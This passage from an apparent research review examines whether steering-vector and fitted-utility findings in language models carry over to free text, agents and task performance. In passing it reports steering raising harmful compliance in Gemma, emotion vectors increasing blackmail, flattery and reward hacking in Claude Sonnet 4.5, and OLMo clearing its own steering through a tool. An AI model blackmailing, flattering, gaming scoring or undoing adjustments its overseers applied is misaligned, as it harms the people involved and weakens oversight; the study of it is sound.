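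The ratings of 0 and 12 are also hard to treat as measurements. A model that goes beyond the top of a scale may be writing more emphatically. The examples come from three prompts, and Gilg and colleagues give no averages for them.

Where the researchers name a layer for their open-ended tests, it is L25, close to the L23 of the forced-choice experiments and still inside the window where steering shifts choices. Strength is a bigger problem, because free text becomes incoherent at strengths that leave most forced choices readable. After checking coherence, the researchers limited the strength to 0.05. When they steered every token, a judge found at most 4% of replies incoherent up to that strength, but 11% at 0.07 and 97% at 0.10. In the forced-choice test, only about 10% were incoherent at 0.10.

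Positive steering also made Gemma more likely to comply with harmful requests, so the vector's effect on free text is at least partly a change in how readily Gemma complies.

### Making a persona more like itself

Under the evil persona, positive steering made Gemma's open-ended replies more evil. On questions that asked it to reflect on itself, a judge's average evilness rating rose from 3.14 to 4.9 at a strength of +0.03. Negative steering moved the replies back towards the assistant's usual voice. Without a persona prompt, the rating stayed at 1.02, the bottom of the scale, at every strength. A contrarian persona also seemed to become more contrarian. Gilg and colleagues conclude that the vector amplifies whichever persona is active.

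One of the paper's own examples suggests a simpler mechanism. Asked what makes a meaningful life, the unsteered model refused to play the evil persona and praised empathy and growth. With steering at +0.05, it played the character enthusiastically. Steering may therefore have removed a refusal without making the character any crueller. Suppose that refusing the role scores 1 and playing it scores 5. The average would rise from 3.14 to 4.9 if the share of replies in character went from 54% to 98%, even if those replies were no crueller than before.

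Gilg and colleagues describe this example as a suppressed refusal too, but say the self-reflection questions contain nothing to refuse. But the model can still refuse to play the role. Comparing only the replies that stay in character would show whether steering also intensifies the persona.

### Steering a single passage

In a more precise experiment, Gilg and colleagues steered the model only while it read one passage of a long prompt, so the vector could not act directly on the words of the reply. They used nine scenarios in which a routine business request conceals an ethical problem. In one, a chief financial officer wants help with an email that tips off a friend about an unannounced acquisition. Each scenario also had a harmless version, with an ordinary detail in place of the problem.

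Without steering, Gemma never raised ethical concerns about the harmless versions. It raised them in 49% of cases when the researchers steered the ordinary detail at −0.05, and in 2% when they steered a neutral passage of similar length elsewhere in the prompt. Positive steering over a real problem made Gemma less likely to mention the problem.

This is better evidence that the vector matters outside forced choices than the willingness ratings are, because the prompt offered no options, the reply was unsteered, and the effect depended on which passage the researchers steered. But the sample is small. Nine scenarios with five trials each give 45 replies, so the two percentages would correspond to 22 replies and 1.

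The control result is also puzzling, because both passages were innocuous. If a negative push lowers the value of whatever it covers, Gemma's replies should have criticized the neutral passage too. Perhaps they did, but the judge counted only mentions of one specific issue. Or the neutral passage may have been too unrelated to the request to be worth a comment. Checking the control replies for concerns about the steered passage would help settle this.

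The experiment also doesn't show that the vector changed a preference. If the vector made the passage seem suspicious, Gemma would raise the same concerns even if its preference for the task stayed the same. Gilg and colleagues could check this by steering the same passages along a direction for harmfulness, and by asking Gemma to choose between the steered request and another one.

### Essays for and against

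The valence–assent axis in Qwen2.5-14B provides a closer match between forced choice and free text, because Lu and colleagues found it in answers that supported or opposed a statement, then used it to steer essays about such statements. They asked the model to "critically evaluate" a controversial claim and include a one-sentence conclusion. As they steered more strongly, the essays moved from opposition to support. The stance of the conclusion rose by 0.785 per unit of strength and the stance of the reasoning by 0.467. If both use the same scale, the reasoning shifted about 60% as much as the conclusion.

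The shift in the reasoning matters because a vector that only promoted words like "support" in the answer slot would not have changed the argument. Lu and colleagues also classified many of the essays as soundly reasoned, with 66.7% at the strongest push towards opposition and 36.7% at the strongest push towards support. The instruction to be critical may explain part of this difference, because it fits opposition more easily than support.

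So a direction found in forced choices can shape a long piece of text. But the essay prompt is still a single two-sided question, so here too the axis may encode only the verdict the model is about to give. The experiment doesn't test whether the axis affects the model's choice of subject or its willingness to write at all.

### Preference, mood, tone and readiness to comply

Steering can change a model's behaviour in free text without changing what the model prefers. If an experimenter adds a vector while the model reads about one task, the vector might change any of four things. The table gives the simplest expectation for each.

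| The push changes | Choice between two harmless tasks | Response to a single request | Text on other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| preference for one task | shifts towards or away from that task | changes for that task only | no change |
| mood | may shift either way | may change what the model does | changes |
| tone | no change | same action in different words | changes |
| readiness to comply | little change | more or fewer refusals | little change |

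Mood needs its own row, as work on emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows. Sofroniew and colleagues report that these vectors influence how often the model resorts to blackmail, flatters users, and engages in reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in a task's scoring instead of doing the task). In their account, the vectors push the model to act as a person with the corresponding emotion might.

Blackmail is an action, so a change in its frequency is more than a change in tone, but tone could still be part of the cause. The vector for "desperate" directly raises the probability of words such as "urgent" and "bankrupt", and an agent that describes its situation as urgent may then act on that description. An experimenter could test this by keeping the agent's written notes, rerunning the model on them without steering, and comparing what it does next.

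The effect doesn't have to involve a preference either. A desperate person may do something they would reject when calm, even though they value the same outcomes. If steering towards desperation made blackmail more common but left the fitted utilities of the outcomes unchanged, "mood" would describe the effect better than "preference".

Emotional steering also seems unreliable for moving decisions in a chosen direction. *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents* (2026) found that this steering changed decisions in games across several model families, but often not in the way the same emotion would affect people. The shifts in one model did not predict those in another. Reasoning before answering may not help. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that it can make models more vulnerable to emotional steering, because they produce reasons that fit the emotion.

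Research on tool use separates readiness to act from preference more clearly. *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering* (2026) describes a direction that makes agents call tools more often. Steered agents still nearly always called the right tool: search for 100% of calls on factual questions, a calculator for 99% on mathematics problems and Python for 90% on coding tasks. The direction thus affected whether agents used a tool much more than which tool they used. A forced choice between search and a calculator might not have revealed this effect.

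A direction found using controlled prompts can also work in agents. In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026), a direction fitted to a contrast between controlled requests also worked on new tasks and interfaces. For some new domains, the researchers adjusted its strength using examples from that domain. On τ²-Bench, a benchmark for agents that use tools, they used fixed multiples of the original vector, which is closer to a proper transfer test. These results show that such transfer is possible, but a utility direction may not transfer, because deciding which goal to pursue is more complex than deciding whether to call a tool.

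### Letting a model remove its own steering

Berg and Kaiser tested whether OLMo-2-32B would act to change its own steering. They told the model it was in a "technical configuration session" and that they had applied an "adjustment" to it, without explaining what the adjustment did. After two turns with steering on, they gave it one tool that applied the adjustment to its next response and another that cleared it. In each of eight further rounds, the model reported how things were going and could call a tool. Steering was off in the first of these rounds and on by default after that.

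The model cleared the steering on about 35% of turns at the full negative dose of the valence vector and on about 21% at half that dose. The rate was about 7% for random directions of the same length and 4% to 5% for positive steering. In one conversation, the model cleared the negative steering in the same turn in which it wrote that, as an AI, it had no personal experiences.

The model seldom sought positive steering. After exposure to the full positive dose, it applied the adjustment in the first round of 13.5% of conversations. That is more than the 6.5% for random directions, but not reliably more than the 10% without steering during exposure.

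This experiment avoids two weaknesses of forced choice because it measures an action and the model didn't have to take it. But the negative steering was active while the model decided whether to remove it. The steering may have made the model's reports gloomier, and a call to a tool named "reset" fits naturally in a gloomy report. It may also have made the word "reset" more likely. Either effect could lead the model to remove the steering often, even if it didn't value being without it.

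This could also explain why the model avoided negative steering but did not seek positive steering. Berg and Kaiser measured removal with steering on, but measured seeking mainly in the first round, when steering was off. A fairer comparison would offer both tools with steering off and let the model decide what to apply to its next response. They could also add a second reset tool that clears something irrelevant, such as a display setting. If negative steering increased calls to both reset tools, it would have created a general tendency to reset things.

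The experiment also used a valence vector in one model. No equivalent result exists for a direction fitted to utilities, although the same tools would work with the preference vector on Gemma.

### Do fitted utilities predict what models do?

If a utility direction matters outside forced choices, the utilities should predict behaviour there. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) measured five leading models' preferences between various entities, then tested whether the models' behaviour in other settings reflected them. The models' donation advice and refusals followed their preferences. The results for task performance were mixed, and the researchers found no evidence that preferences made a difference on complex agentic tasks.

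Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested performance more directly in seven models. They first fitted utilities to each model's choices between outcomes, such as saving the lives of people from different countries. These utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations for an imagined competition. Each prompt included a promise that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the piece won. The prompts came in pairs, with one outcome that ranked high in the model's own utilities and one that ranked low. A panel of three language models compared the two resulting pieces without seeing the promises.

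| Comparison | How often the first piece won | Clear improvements, out of 28 combinations of model and task |
|---|---|---|
| high-utility against low-utility outcome | 51.2% | 0 |
| urged to make an effort against not urged | 76.8% | 25 |
| "world-class" against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 10 |

The result for utility is no better than chance, and its confidence interval of 48.7% to 53.6% rules out a large average effect. Bigger gaps in utility didn't help. The effort instruction shows that the models could write better and that the judges could recognize the improvement. High-utility outcomes also did no better than the prompt that the effort instruction had easily beaten. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that preferences measured by forced choice do not work as incentives.

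Their outcomes cover a limited range, however. In three of the four sets, every outcome saves the lives of people or animals, so even the low-ranked ones are good. When the researchers promised to fund harmful causes instead, the models' writing won only 40.5% of comparisons against what they wrote with no promise, so a promised consequence can affect the work. The harmful causes may have lowered quality because their utility was far below the range in the main test, or because training had taught the models to resist them. Fitting utilities to harmful and beneficial causes together would show whether quality falls as utility falls or drops only when a cause is harmful.

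It also matters whether the preference is for an outcome or a task. In the discussion under *do llms have desires*, a commenter cited a study in which models' reports of their motivation matched their choices. The reply pointed out that a model's report of how much it likes a task may be a prediction of how well it will perform. Zhou and Ackerman avoid this problem by keeping the task the same and changing only the outcome. Gilg and colleagues fitted utilities for tasks, so those utilities could predict the quality of Gemma's work simply because Gemma prefers tasks it does well.

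The two studies suggest that preferences show up when a model has to favour one thing over another, as in advice about donations, and mostly disappear when it can only vary how hard it works. We would expect this if utilities mainly affect which option a model selects. But they don't predict every selection. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), models playing strategic games favoured their own payoff more, and showed less concern for other players and the environment, than preferences fitted to dedicated questions had suggested.

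These studies measured behaviour without steering, but the writing competition could easily become a steering experiment. The experimenter would add the preference vector only while the model reads the sentence about what the sponsor will fund, using a layer and strength from the forced-choice tests. Steering would stop before the model writes the piece, and judges would compare the result with a piece from a run with no steering. The experimenter would also ask the model to choose between the steered outcome and another. If steering changed that choice but not the quality of the writing, the vector would affect which outcome the model selects without increasing its effort towards that outcome.
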